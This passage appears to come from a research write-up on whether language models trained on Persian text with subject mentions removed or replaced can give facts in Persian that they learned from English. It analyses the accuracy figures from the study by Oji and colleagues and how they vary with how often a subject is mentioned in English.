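Removing only the sentences that contain both subject and answer is too weak a test of the link to English, because neighbouring sentences can still connect the two. Among the facts it got wrong in English, the model trained on the remaining Persian text got 32% right in Persian statements, compared with 25% for the English model. It had evidently learned some of them from that text.

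The strictest version leaves out every sentence about the subject. "Einstein" never appeared in Persian script in this model's Persian training, so the model is very unlikely to have a stored representation of the name in that form. It might still identify the name from its letters, because Persian spells foreign names by sound. When tested with statements, it was correct on 37.8% of the facts it got right in English and 24.9% of those it didn't. Oji and colleagues take the difference as a sign of limited transfer, because the English model had almost no gap (25.9% and 24.8%).

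This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that can read Persian can guess a person's country from a name in either language, so the same facts will tend to be easy in both, whereas the English model can't do this in Persian. In the question format, the English model also had a gap of almost 10 points, compared with 15 for the model trained without the subjects. Any transfer to a name that the model has never seen is therefore small.

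The neutral sentences restore the name but not the facts about the entity. The researchers wrote 100 for each type of entity, such as people or cities, and made sure every sentence was true of all subjects of that type. A model can learn from them that a string is a person's name, but not which person it names. With these sentences, accuracy was lower than with no mention of the name when the test used statements, but higher when it used questions. Seeing a Persian name is therefore not enough for a model to connect it reliably to facts it learned in English.

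Oji and colleagues suggest that the neutral sentences may give the name a shallow meaning of its own in Persian, or that the model memorises the repeated sentences. Memorising would fit the difference between the formats, because the neutral sentences are statements and so could interfere more when the model completes another statement about the same name.

The results also depend on how often the subject is mentioned in English. In the version whose Persian text omitted the subjects, the model's accuracy in Persian was no better than the baseline for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, even on facts it got right in English. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, it also got 46–51% of such facts right in Persian. Complete Persian text raised the figure from 51% to 82% for subjects with 1 to 10 million English mentions. Entity frequency has a similar effect in RedirectQA,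 but here there is no need to estimate how common the second name was, because the researchers removed it from the Persian text.

Adding sentences that state only that the Persian and English names refer to the same person would best separate the accounts, but the experiment does not include this condition. With those sentences added, a model that learns to map both names to one state should be able to give in Persian many of the facts it can give in English, while a model with a separate entry for each string would gain only the translation of the name.
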